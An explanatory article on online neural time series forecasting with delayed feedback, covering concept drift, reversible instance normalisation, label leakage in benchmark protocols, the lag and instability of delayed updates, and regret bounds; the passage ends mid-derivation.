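# How neural forecasters adapt online when feedback arrives late

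## Forecasting a stream whose patterns change

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past measurements. Power companies, weather services, retailers and traders rely on it. Many forecasters are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of weights that are set by training so that the outputs match historical data. A network trained once on old data tends to lose accuracy when the process behind the data changes. Online forecasting updates the network as new measurements arrive. But a network that forecasts a whole day at once gets its full correction only after that day ends.

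### The task

A meter that records a city's electricity load every hour produces a stream, a growing sequence of values v_1, v_2, v_3 and so on. At hour t, the forecast origin, a forecaster reads the latest 96 values (the lookback window, of length L = 96), which cover four days, and predicts the next 24 (the horizon, H = 24). An hour later the window slides forward by one value and the forecaster makes 24 new predictions, so each hour of load gets 24 forecasts, made between 24 hours and one hour ahead. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) uses this lookback length with horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps.

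*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2025) uses the usual notation, in which the input is X_t = (v_{t−L+1}, …, v_t) and the values to be predicted are Y_t = (v_{t+1}, …, v_{t+H}). The pair (X_t, Y_t) is one sample, and Y_t is its target or label. If the stream carries N quantities at once, such as the loads of 321 customers, each v_t is a list of N numbers and each quantity is called a channel. A model F with weights θ produces the forecast Ŷ_t = F(X_t; θ).

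The standard score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all forecast origins, channels and horizon steps. Researchers nearly always compute it on standardised data, after subtracting the training-period mean from every value and dividing by the training-period standard deviation. An MSE of 1 is then roughly what a forecaster would get by always predicting the training mean, provided the series keeps its old level and spread. Because errors are squared, large misses weigh heavily, and one hour that is wrong by three standard deviations adds as much to the score as nine hours that are each wrong by one.

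### All at once, or one step at a time

A model can forecast the next 24 hours in two ways. Iterative (or recursive) forecasting trains the model to predict only the next hour. To reach further ahead, the model adds its own prediction to the window as if it were a measurement and predicts the following hour, repeating this until it has 24 predictions. Direct forecasting gives the model 24 outputs and trains them together against the 24 values that followed.

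Iterated forecasting lets errors build up, because a mistake about the first hour becomes part of the input for the second. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that iterated predictions vary less from one fitted model to another, but that direct forecasting is more accurate when the horizon is long or a good one-step model is hard to obtain. Their one-layer linear models, which forecast directly, beat Transformer forecasters on nine benchmarks, often by 20 to 50 per cent. Most of those Transformers also forecast directly, so the result is stronger evidence for simple models than for direct over iterated forecasting.

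The case for direct forecasting is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a broad survey of the field, treats the choice as an empirical question, since recursion makes better use of the data when the model has the right form and the direct strategy is safer when it does not. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear recursive model using the last two values can express any two-step forecast that is linear in those values. If the model predicts the next value as b₁ times the latest value plus b₂ times the one before, applying it twice gives a two-step forecast with weights b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. Any pair of two-step weights can arise this way, because solving for b₁ means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real root. For nonlinear models,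 the comparison can go either way. In a test on transformer temperature data, with a horizon of only two steps and a deliberately tiny network, recursion had a lower average error over 50 runs but a larger spread between runs.

Results at a two-step horizon are weak evidence about horizons of 24 or 96 steps, and the online forecasting work has kept using the direct form. Zhao and Shen explicitly adopt it, citing evidence that it does better over long horizons. The drawback is that a direct model has a complete label for its forecast only after H steps, while an iterative model can check its next-hour prediction after one hour.

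### Two kinds of change

Suppose the grid operator recalibrates the city's meter and every reading comes out 5 per cent higher. The model's input windows now have a different distribution, but the relation between four days of load and the fifth can stay the same. A rule such as "Thursday resembles Wednesday" holds at either scale. This is covariate shift, which *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) defines as a change in the input distribution P(X) without a change in the conditional distribution P(Y | X). Covariate shift can still make a neural network's forecasts worse, because the network has learned the relation only over the range of inputs in its training data.

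If a large factory gives up its Saturday shift, a forecast issued at the end of Friday has the same Tuesday-to-Friday lookback window as before, but the Saturday that follows is different. This change in P(Y | X) is concept drift. Huang and colleagues give interventions and regime changes as typical causes. No fixed rule from X to Y can be right both before and after the change, so the model has to adapt or it needs an input that distinguishes the two situations.

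In a real stream, a change in the inputs is hard to separate from a change in the relation between the inputs and the values to be predicted, because today's values become tomorrow's inputs. By Monday night the lookback window contains the quieter Saturday, so the input distribution has shifted too. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, call the change in inputs "temporal shift" and point out that an influential 2014 survey counted both kinds of change as concept drift. It is more useful to reserve "concept drift" for the change in the relation, because the forecasting remedy that takes the least compute works only on the inputs.

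### What per-window normalisation repairs

That remedy is reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced. Standardisation uses one mean and one standard deviation from the training period for everything that comes later. RevIN computes them afresh for each lookback window x. With μ_x and σ_x as the window's own mean and standard deviation, the model f receives

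x̃ = (x − μ_x) / σ_x

and its output goes back to the original scale as

ŷ = σ_x · f(x̃) + μ_x.

The original version also applies a learned scale α and offset β after the first step and undoes them before the second. Suppose the city's load averages 500 megawatts with a standard deviation of 80 this year, and 600 megawatts with a standard deviation of 96 next year. Two windows of the same shape, one from each year, then become identical inputs, and the second formula returns each forecast to the right level.

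Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained the same network with and without RevIN's components and tested it on later dates and on users absent from training. On electricity data, with a 168-hour lookback and a 24-hour horizon, the MSE was 23.55 under ordinary standardisation and 0.93 under RevIN. Some of that gain must reflect differences in size between users rather than change over time. On road traffic data, where the training and test periods resembled each other, RevIN had a slightly higher error (7.30 against 6.51). The learned α and β made almost no difference anywhere.

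RevIN does not solve the problem of the factory's changed Saturdays. The Friday window is the same before and after the change, so its normalised version is also the same, and a model with fixed weights returns the same forecast. Berthelier and colleagues show this effect in real data from one electricity user, where similar lookback windows are followed by different days. They also note that normalisation discards level and scale, which may themselves help predict what comes next.

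The restoring step also relies on the window's statistics being a fair guide to the horizon. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, found that adding RevIN to a linear model on the Electricity dataset raised the MSE at H = 96 from 13.3 to 104.0, which they attribute to extreme outliers in the lookback windows. The mean absolute error only about doubled, so a few very inaccurate forecasts probably account for most of the increase in MSE. Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a robust measure of spread reduced the MSE to 12.9.

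Zhao and Shen used RevIN in all their forecasting networks and still found that updating the weights online lowered the errors in most cases. They take this as a sign that more complex drift remains after normalisation. That is plausible, but they trained each network on only the first fifth of its series, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training data.

### One online update

The basic tool for changing the weights is a single step of gradient descent. At time t the newest sample with a complete label is (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), in the running example the forecast issued 24 hours ago. The procedure runs the current model on that old window again and computes the squared error against what actually happened. It then works out the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the error would rise if that weight increased a little. Finally it moves every weight a small distance in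 the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the error with respect to θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the weight update. The model then forecasts from today's window X_t. An hour later the cycle repeats with the next sample, starting from the updated weights, so small updates add up.

The effect is easy to follow in a linear model. The forecast is Ŷ = WX, where W is a table of weights with one row per future hour and one column per past hour, and e = Ŷ − Y is the list of 24 errors. With the squared error averaged over the horizon, the update subtracts (2η/H) · e · Xᵀ from W, so each weight changes in proportion to the error at its future hour times the input at its past hour. On a new window X′, the forecast moves by −(2η/H)(X · X′) e, which is yesterday's error pattern with its sign reversed, scaled by how closely the old window matches the new one. If the model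 was too low yesterday evening and today's window resembles yesterday's, the forecast for this evening goes up, which is the right correction only if yesterday's error still applies.

### The networks and the test streams

Most adaptation methods attach to an existing forecasting network, the backbone. Four recur in this literature.

- TCN, the temporal convolutional network, slides small learned filters along the time axis.
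- PatchTST is a Transformer, a network built on learned weightings between parts of its input. It cuts each channel's window into short segments and relates the segments to one another.
- iTransformer is also a Transformer, but it treats each channel's whole window as one unit and relates the channels to one another.
- DLinear, from Zeng and colleagues, splits the window into a moving-average trend and a remainder, applies one linear layer to each, and adds the results.

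The benchmark streams are public recordings. The table follows Zhao and Shen's description and adds a last column that converts 24 steps into clock time.

| Stream | What it records | Channels | Sampling interval | Time steps | H = 24 covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | electricity transformer load and oil temperature | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 1 day |
| ETTm1 | electricity transformer load and oil temperature | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 6 hours |
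| Weather | air temperature, humidity and other readings | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 4 hours |
| Electricity (ECL) | consumption of individual clients | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 1 day |
| Traffic | road occupancy on San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 1 day |

Studies of online forecasting commonly divide each stream in time order, with 20 per cent for training, 5 per cent for validation and 75 per cent for testing. On ECL that means about seven months of training, less than a full seasonal cycle, followed by more than two years of testing. Zhao and Shen defend the split by arguing that online learning matters most where training data are scarce. The split also puts a frozen model, one that receives no updates after deployment, at a disadvantage.

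Errors from different papers are not comparable and can differ hugely. For DLinear on Electricity at H = 96, Zeng and colleagues report an MSE of 0.140, while Fu and Yang report 13.3. Standardisation can produce such gaps. If a client used almost no power during the training period, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it makes the errors enormous once consumption picks up. The scale of the errors therefore depends on where the training period ends.

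MSEs from different papers are not always comparable, even when the papers use the same split. Lau and colleagues and Zhao and Shen both use 20:5:75, but for a frozen PatchTST on ECL at H = 24, Lau and colleagues report an MSE of about 17 and Zhao and Shen report 4.207. Their lookback lengths differ (96 against 512), and so do the lengths of their ETT series. The printed formulas are not a reliable guide to how the scores were computed either. Zhao and Shen's formula omits the division by H, but their scores suggest that they did divide. Their frozen PatchTST scores 0.378 on Traffic at H = 24 and 0.403 at H = 96, whereas a sum over four times as many steps would be about four times as large. An MSE of 5 on ECL can be judged only against the frozen backbone's score from the same experiment.

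## When the labels arrive, and how evaluations hid the delay

Several influential evaluations of online forecasters did not wait the H steps needed for a complete label. They trained models on values that did not yet exist when the forecast was due, then scored the forecasts mostly on those same values, which made the methods look more accurate than they would be in use.

### What a forecaster can learn from at time t

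Suppose the value v_10 has just arrived in a stream with L = 5 and H = 4, the lengths Lau and colleagues use in their illustrations. The forecaster reads v_6 to v_10 and has to predict v_11 to v_14. The table lists the samples it could train on before making that forecast, plus the one it is about to forecast.

| Forecast origin | Input window | Target | Target values that exist at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
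| 5 | v_1 to v_5 | v_6 to v_9 | all 4 |
| 6 | v_2 to v_6 | v_7 to v_10 | all 4 |
| 7 | v_3 to v_7 | v_8 to v_11 | 3 |
| 8 | v_4 to v_8 | v_9 to v_12 | 2 |
| 9 | v_5 to v_9 | v_10 to v_13 | 1 |
| 10 | v_6 to v_10 | v_11 to v_14 | none |

The target of a forecast issued at origin s ends with v_{s+H}, so at time t the target is complete only if s + H ≤ t. The newest complete sample is therefore (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), which comes from origin 6 in this example. The targets of the next H − 1 origins are only partly observed. Zhao and Shen count a sample as valid for training only when all H target values exist.

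One step later, v_11 arrives. It completes the target of origin 7, adds one more value to the targets of origins 8 and 9, and gives origin 10 its first known value. After the initial wait, one new complete sample arrives at every step, so the delay does not make training samples scarcer, but each is at least H steps old.

Only the labels are delayed. The value v_10 is already in the model's input window, so an unusual reading can change the next forecast at once. Weight updates can use v_10 only as the last of the four targets of origin 6, or through the incomplete targets of origins 7 to 9. On the benchmark streams with H = 96, the newest complete sample is 16 hours behind the current input for Weather, one day behind for ETTm1 and four days behind for the hourly streams.

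### The protocol inherited from FSNet

In *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced FSNet, a convolutional forecaster that adjusts each of its layers using recent gradients. They describe online forecasting as a sequence of rounds. In each round, the model receives a lookback window, predicts the next H steps, then receives the true values and uses them to improve later rounds. This is the usual scheme of online learning, and it suits tasks where the answer arrives before the next prediction, such as classifying one item at a time or forecasting with H = 1. With a longer horizon and a window that moves one step per round, the next round starts H − 1 steps before all the true values are available.

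The official code for FSNet, and for a later method called OneNet that combines two forecasting networks, ignored this difference. According to Zhao and Shen, both programs updated the model on (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}) before forecasting from X_t. In the example, the model trains on origin 9, whose target is v_10 to v_13, and then forecasts v_11 to v_14. Three of the four forecast values have therefore already been training targets, and v_11 has been one three times because it also belongs to the targets of origins 7 and 8. In general, the value j steps ahead has already been used in H − j updates when its forecast is scored. With H = 24, only the last of the 24 values has not been used in training.

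This is information leakage, because the update uses values that had not yet been observed when the forecast was due. Lau and colleagues describe the same computation with the clock running H − 1 steps later. At time 11, the model trains on v_8 to v_11, which have all been observed by then. It then takes v_4 to v_8 as input and outputs v_9 to v_12. But only v_12 is a real forecast, and the model makes it without the three newest observations in its input. The model has just trained on the other three values. Both readings give the same scores, and neither describes a forecaster that predicts four steps ahead.

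The linear model from the previous section, in which an update subtracts a share of the old error pattern from the next forecast, shows how the leak lowers the error. Suppose the model issues a 24-hour forecast at noon. An update on the sample from 24 hours ago corrects the prediction for 9 a.m. tomorrow with the error made for 9 a.m. today. A leaked update, on the sample from one hour ago, corrects it with the error for 8 a.m. tomorrow. The neighbouring hour's error is often almost as good as the exact answer, because forecast errors tend to persist from one hour to the next.

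In the appendix to *OneNet*, the 2023 paper that introduced the method, Yi-Fan Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the true values may come only H rounds later, and they report a second set of results under delayed feedback. The version of OneNet built from two plain convolutional networks has an MSE of 0.411 on ETTh2 at H = 1 under both protocols, because a one-step forecast has no leak. With delayed feedback, its MSE rises from 0.772 to 2.639 at H = 24 and from 0.806 to 4.995 at H = 48. The rerun also trains only once every H steps, so part of the increase may come from having fewer updates. Even so, the sixfold increase at H = 48 suggests that the main results were a poor guide to performance in practice.

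### The redefined setting

Lau and colleagues proposed a replacement with two requirements. The score may cover only time steps that the model has not used in an update, and the number of outputs must equal the number of unknown future steps. In the example, the model at time 10 reads v_6 to v_10 and forecasts v_11 to v_14. At time 11 it may update its weights with any observation up to v_11. The evaluation scores the forecast made at time 10 at time 14 or later, when all four values exist.

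By time 14 the model may well have trained on v_11 to v_14. This is legitimate because the evaluation scores the forecast issued at time 10, before that training, and does not run the newer model on the old window. The setting also permits training on incomplete targets. Lau and colleagues' method, DSOF, relies on this by filling in the missing values with predictions.

Delayed Gradient postpones the inherited update by H steps so that older methods can be compared fairly. This is the same as training on (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}) at time t.

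Another way to remove the leak is to forecast only once every H steps, so that all the true values for one forecast have arrived before the next is made. The delayed rerun in the OneNet appendix works this way. Zhao and Shen object that forecasters in practice issue a new forecast at every step, because the near future is easier to predict and each new forecast therefore improves on the last. A grid operator who gets tomorrow's load forecast at noon still wants a better one at 6 p.m. A test that skips the hours in between leaves out most of the forecasts the operator would use.

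### What the delay costs

Zhao and Shen measured the difference between the two update rules. They trained pre-trained FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST models online on the five benchmark streams, with horizons of 24, 48 and 96. In the "Practical" version, the model takes one gradient step on (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}) before each forecast. In the "Optimal" version, it takes the step on (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}), which is impossible outside a simulation. Both versions update all the weights on one sample at a time, and each result averages three runs with different random seeds.

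They report that the Practical update gives an MSE 107 per cent higher on average. The 45 individual gaps in their results average closer to 180 per cent, so the 107 per cent figure must come from a different way of averaging. The increase also varies widely between models. The next table averages the rise in MSE over the five streams.

| Model | H = 24 | H = 48 | H = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 31% | 53% | 73% |
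| FSNet | 85% | 106% | 141% |
| OneNet | 331% | 425% | 378% |

The gap tends to grow with the horizon for PatchTST and FSNet, although FSNet's gap on the Traffic stream shrinks from 26 per cent at H = 24 to 15 per cent at H = 96. OneNet's gap is largest at H = 48.

The ranking of the models also changes. With the infeasible update, OneNet has the lowest error in 12 of the 15 combinations of stream and horizon. With the feasible update, it has the highest error in 11 of the 15, and PatchTST is best in all of them. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's high error to its many parameters, which make it prone to overfitting the newest training samples.

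The infeasible update's advantage is smaller in mean absolute error. For PatchTST, it brings no gain on the Electricity stream (ECL), and on Traffic it is slightly worse than the feasible update at H = 24 and H = 48. Zhao and Shen suspect that online learning helps mainly in rare episodes when the frozen model is far off, and squared error gives those episodes more weight.

### Is the gap a measure of drift?

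Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to concept drift. They argue that conditions have changed since the sample from H steps ago, and that the gap widens with H because more can change in a longer time. Drift probably contributes, but the infeasible update uses more than fresher data. Its target also contains H − 1 of the H values about to be scored, and this overlap grows with the horizon, from 23 of 24 values to 95 of 96. The experiment changes the age of the training sample and the amount of leaked information together, so it cannot separate their effects.

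A series without drift shows how large the leaked part can be. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, here with an average squared size of 1, and this rule never changes. The best forecast for every future value is the latest observed one. Its expected squared error j steps ahead is j, which averages 12.5 over a horizon of 24.

A simple corrector could add the newest complete error pattern to the forecast, position by position. If the pattern is 24 steps old, it is unrelated to the coming errors, and the average squared error doubles to 25. If the pattern is one step old, as in the inherited protocol, the forecast of each future value is in effect the value just before it plus one random step, and the squared error is 2 at every position. By Zhao and Shen's measure, the delay raises the error by 1,150 per cent, and at H = 48 it would raise it by 2,350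 per cent. Real errors are less persistent than this, and a gradient step applies only a small part of the last error, so the example is an upper extreme. Still, the gap and its growth with H can both appear without concept drift, in a series whose rule never changes.

The random walk also suggests a check on real data. With the leak, its error is 2 at every horizon, while the error of a forecast without the leak grows with the horizon. On ETTm1, PatchTST with the infeasible update has an MSE of 0.245 at H = 24 (six hours), 0.240 at H = 48 (12 hours) and 0.236 at H = 96 (24 hours). With the feasible update, the errors are 0.455, 0.598 and 0.674. Even a model perfectly fitted to current conditions should predict a full day less accurately than six hours, so a flat error points to a leak. PatchTST's errors on Weather are also nearly flat (0.546, 0.565 and 0.547). On ETTh2 and ECL, the infeasible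 errors rise with the horizon, so the check gives no clear sign of a leak there.

The gap also varies between models. On ECL at H = 96 it is 3 per cent for PatchTST, 116 per cent for FSNet and 416 per cent for OneNet, although the stream and its drift are the same for all three. The gap therefore depends largely on how strongly each model reacts to its latest training sample, and it does not measure how much the data changed. PatchTST's 3 per cent also shows that a leak does not guarantee a large gain. Its update used 95 of the 96 scored values as targets, but one small step on one sample barely changed the forecasts.

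### Inflated scores and longer delays

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Training on the Future* by varying the delay itself. In their evaluation, the label for a forecast made at step s becomes available for updates only at step s + d. The inherited protocol corresponds to d = 1, and d = H is the shortest delay that avoids leakage. Delays longer than H are common in practice because checking the readings and loading them into a database take time after the last value has occurred.

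In this design, the inputs stay current while the labels lag. This would suit a utility that feeds raw meter readings to its forecaster immediately but trains only on verified ones. If verification takes a day and the horizon is 24 hours, then d = 48, and the newest usable sample is a forecast issued two days ago. The wait for verification also shortens the known part of every incomplete target, because a value can't serve as a label until it is verified.

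Fentazi and colleagues kept the forecasting network frozen and replayed the same forecasts, with a lookback of 96 and a horizon of 24, for every correction method and delay. Differences in error therefore come only from the correction. One of the simplest methods adds a running average of past errors to the forecast, giving each new error a weight of 5 per cent. On ETTh2 with a DLinear backbone, this bias corrector's MSE rises 83 per cent, from 0.78 at a delay of d = 1 to 1.42 at d = 24. With PatchTST, it rises 110 per cent, from 0.63 to 1.32.

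For DLinear, the leak determines whether the corrector appears worth using. The frozen model has an MSE of 1.29, and repeating the last observed value gives 1.12. The corrector seems to beat both by a wide margin when it uses leaked labels, but it does worse than both when it has to wait for the labels to arrive. The PatchTST result is less informative because the frozen network was so poorly trained (MSE 6.80) that the corrector helps with or without the leak.

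Inflation is not always this large. On ETTm1, a slowly adapting linear filter has an error only 6 to 8 per cent higher without the leak, while a quickly adapting version has an error 76 per cent higher. In the same tests, Fentazi and colleagues ran another linear corrector, which learns by gradient steps scaled to the size of its inputs. Its results at four step sizes show the pattern more fully. These are its errors on ETTm1 with DLinear, where the frozen model has an error of 1.53.

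| Step size | MSE at d = 1 (leaky) | MSE at d = 24 (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 2.13 |

Larger steps help this corrector when the labels leak, so anyone who tuned it under the inherited protocol would choose the largest step. In real use, where the labels do not leak, larger steps hurt, and the largest would give worse results than no correction. A similar reversal may explain OneNet's fall in Zhao and Shen's ranking, since a method that reacts strongly to its latest errors gains the most when those errors come from the future. Zhao and Shen attribute the fall to overfitting by the large network, and both explanations could be true.

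Delays beyond H help to separate leakage from ageing, because no setting from d = 24 upward uses future values. On ETTh2 with DLinear, the bias corrector's error is 1.42 at d = 24, 1.53 at d = 48 and 1.72 at d = 96. Going from d = 1 to d = 24 added 0.64, while the next 24 steps of delay added 0.11. The leak therefore looks like the larger part of the gap, but some of the 0.64 could be ageing, since errors may lose most of their value in the first few hours. With PatchTST, the move away from the leaky protocol added 0.69, and the next 24 steps added more error than they did with DLinear, 0.28. Older labels do increase error on this stream, as Zhao and Shen's account would predict.

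On ETTm1, the same corrector does better with older labels. Its error with DLinear falls from 2.64 at d = 24 to 2.23 at d = 48 and 1.59 at d = 96. ETTm1 has a reading every 15 minutes, so with a delay of 24 steps the corrector uses errors from six hours earlier, at a different time of day, while with 96 steps it uses errors from the same time on the previous day. A training sample can therefore differ from the current forecast because of the daily cycle as well as drift, and on a stream with a strong cycle the newest complete error may not be the most useful.

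## Why learning from recent errors lags behind

Zhao and Shen measured the gap between delayed and undelayed updates, but that gap combines the effect of older training samples with the effect of the leak. A forecaster with a single adjustable number shows the effect of age alone, because one equation describes its whole learning process. The numbers from this example are only illustrative.

### A level that moves steadily

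Suppose a frozen model's forecasts of the city's load are off by some amount, and a correction w, added to every forecast, is meant to cancel the error. Let m_t be the correction that a forecast issued at time t needs, and let it grow by δ per step. The label of that forecast reveals y_t = m_t + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², but only at time t + H. The newest value available at time t is therefore y_{t−H}, and each update moves the correction part of the way towards it:

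w_t = w_{t−1} + η (y_{t−H} − w_{t−1})

In this model, η is the share of the discrepancy that one update removes, which is not quite the same as a real network's learning rate. For a linear forecaster with a normalised lookback window of 96 values and H = 24, one gradient step removes a share equal to eight times the learning rate, so η = 0.2 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.025.

After a while w also rises by δ per step and stays a fixed distance ℓ behind m_t. On average, the newest label is then m_t − δH and the old correction is m_t − δ − ℓ, so the discrepancy is ℓ + δ − δH. A share η of it must equal δ, the distance that w covers in one step. Solving for the lag gives

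ℓ = δH + δ(1 − η)/η

With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the lag is 0.05 at H = 1, 0.28 at H = 24 and 1.00 at H = 96. The first term is how far the level moves before the label arrives. The second term, 0.04 in all three cases, comes from averaging over old labels, and a larger η shrinks it. Even with η = 1, which copies the newest label, the lag is 0.24 at H = 24 and 0.96 at H = 96.

Copying the newest label also copies its noise. With step size η and label noise variance σ², each update keeps (1 − η)² of the variance already in w and adds η²σ², so the variance settles at σ²η/(2 − η). This equals σ²/9 at η = 0.2 and σ² at η = 1. The formula assumes that the noise is independent between labels. Labels from neighbouring origins share all but one of their H values, so averaging them removes less noise than it would if their noise were independent.

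The best η minimizes the squared lag plus the noise variance. For δ = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is about 0.07 at H = 1, 0.11 at H = 24 and 0.18 at H = 96. Under steady drift, the corrector should therefore learn faster when the delay is longer, because a little extra lag adds more squared error when the lag is already large. A corrector that also estimated the slope δ could add the missing δH and remove the lag completely, but only while the level keeps moving in a straight line.

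### A level that rises and falls

Much of the change in real streams reverses. Let the needed correction follow a cycle of P steps, m_t = A sin(2πt/P), and give the learner every advantage: no noise, and perfect tracking H steps late, so that w_t = m_{t−H}. The remaining error is

m_t − m_{t−H} = 2A sin(πH/P) · cos(2πt/P − πH/P)

Suppose the correction a forecaster needs follows a sine wave with amplitude A and period P, and the learner tracks it perfectly but with a delay of H. The average squared error is then 2A² sin²(πH/P). A correction fixed at zero, the mean of the cycle, has an average squared error of A²/2, so late tracking multiplies the squared error by 4 sin²(πH/P). This factor exceeds 1 when H/P lies between 1/6 and 5/6, which makes late correction worse than none. It reaches 4 when the delay is half a cycle, because the learner then adds the correction with the wrong sign. When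 H = P the factor is zero, and the delay does no harm.

The table gives the factor for cycles that occur in the benchmark streams.

| Cycle in the errors | Steps per cycle | H = 24 | H = 48 | H = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, hourly readings | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weekly, hourly readings | 168 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Daily, 15-minute readings (ETTm1) | 96 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Daily, 10-minute readings (Weather) | 144 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

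A good backbone already forecasts most of the daily pattern, so these factors apply only to whatever cycle remains in its errors, but they still matter in practice. The bias corrector that Fentazi and colleagues tested, a running average of past errors, follows the update equation above with η = 0.05. On a 96-step cycle, it reproduces about 62 per cent of the swing and adds 13 steps of lag. It should therefore multiply the cyclic error by 2.3 at a delay of 24 steps, 2.2 at 48 and 0.6 at 96. On ETTm1 with PatchTST, the measured MSE at those delays was 2.04, 1.84 and 1.02, against 1.14 for the frozen model. The measured errors follow the predicted order, but the changes from the frozen model are smaller than predicted, as one would expect if only part of the error is cyclic.

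The cycle is a special case of a simpler rule for any error that fluctuates around a fixed mean. Let r be the correlation between the error now and the error H steps ago. Correcting the forecast by a share c of the old error multiplies the squared error by 1 + c² − 2cr. Full correction (c = 1) therefore helps only if r is above one half, and the best share is c = r. If the correlation from one hour to the next is 0.97 and decays geometrically, r is 0.48 after 24 hours and 0.05 after 96, so the best share removes 23 per cent of the squared error at 24 hours and 0.3 per cent at 96.

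### Stored errors can make learning unstable

The update equation compares the old label with the current correction w_{t−1}. Zhao and Shen do the same with a full network by running the old input through the current weights. An alternative that takes less computation is to store the error the forecast had when it was issued. The simplest baseline in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this. It adjusts a correction to the network's internal features, using the gradient at the correction in use when the old forecast was made.

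If the program forecasts first and updates afterwards, the forecast issued at t − H used w_{t−H−1}, and the rule becomes

w_t = w_{t−1} + η (y_{t−H} − w_{t−H−1})

When the level jumps by 1, the next 25 updates at H = 24 all respond to the same error of 1, because no forecast made with a changed correction has a label yet. At η = 0.1, these updates add up to 2.5, so the correction overshoots by 1.5. The following updates then push it back too far.

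To find where this stops being harmless, hold the level constant and write x_t for the distance of w_t from it. Then x_t = x_{t−1} − η x_{t−H−1}. Trying solutions of the form x_t = z^t gives z^{H+1} − z^H + η = 0, and the distance dies out only if every solution z has a size below 1. The first solution to reach size 1 as η grows is a rotation by the angle π/(2H + 1) per step, which happens at

η = 2 sin(π/(4H + 2))

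The limit is 0.064 at H = 24, 0.032 at H = 48 and 0.016 at H = 96. Updating just before each forecast shortens the delay by one step, which raises the limit at H = 24 only to 0.067. Re-forecasting with current weights has no such limit, because its distance is multiplied by 1 − η at every update, regardless of H.

*The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1} − x_n + Ax_{n−k} = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this stability condition, in the equivalent form η < 2 cos(kπ/(2k + 1)) for a delay of k steps, to a 1976 note by Levin and May and a later paper by Kuruklis. The condition reappeared in deep learning when engineers spread training over many machines, each computing gradients on a copy of the weights that the others had since changed. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2019) showed that near a minimum, the product of the learning rate and the curvature of the loss must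 stay below the same limit, roughly π/(2τ + 1) for a delay of τ updates.

They checked this on an image classifier. After 10,000 passes through the data without delay, they introduced delays and continued training, varying both the delay and the learning rate. The largest learning rate at which the network stayed at its minimum fell in inverse proportion to the delay. Standard momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, lowered this limit further, and they recommend omitting it when delays are long. Their data did not drift, so the experiment tested stability, not the ability to follow change.

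Learning from stored errors has one advantage in following change. Under steady drift, the rule settles only when η times the forecast error equals δ, so its lag is δ/η, with no separate δH term. But the delay still matters because it caps η. At H = 24 and δ = 0.01, the lag is at least 0.156, and it is below the 0.24 that perfect tracking leaves only when η is between about 0.042 and 0.064. Corrections already begin to overshoot at an η of about 0.015, and near the cap they oscillate for a long time after every disturbance.

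### What theory guarantees under delay

Online learning theory measures an algorithm's performance by its regret, which is its total loss over T rounds minus that of a comparator chosen in hindsight. If the comparator is the best single fixed model and every label arrives at once, standard methods keep the regret below a constant times √T, so their average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed model as T grows.

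*On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) proves that, for finite sets of actions and observations, a predictor that must commit several steps in advance gets the smallest worst-case regret by subsampling the sequence. On hourly data with H = 24, this means running 24 separate learners, one for each hour of the day. The noon learner receives yesterday's noon label just before its next turn, so no learner has delayed feedback. But each has only T/24 rounds to learn from, and 24 regrets of size √(T/24) add up to √(24T).

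In general, the regret grows like √(HT), and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. A learner with H = 24 needs 24 times as many rounds as one without delay to reach the same average regret per round.

Under drift, even the best fixed model may be bad, so it is a poor standard for judging an algorithm. *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the algorithm with a sequence of models that may change at every round. The sequence's path length, V, is the total distance between successive models. For a constant delay H over T rounds, the paper's method guarantees a regret of at most 16G√(HT(R² + RV)), where R is the radius of the region from which the models come and G is the steepest slope of any loss. The paper also proves a lower bound that grows in the same way with H, T and V.

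If the best model moves by δ per step, V is δT and the regret per round grows like √(δH). The product δH also appears in the steady lag. Once δH exceeds 2R, the best model can cross the whole permitted region before a single label arrives. The lower bound then becomes proportional to T, and regret per round no longer shrinks however long the stream runs.

The proof also shows how the learning rate should respond. With labels that arrive in order, the bound for a single gradient learner has two parts:

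2(R² + RV)/η + G²ηHT

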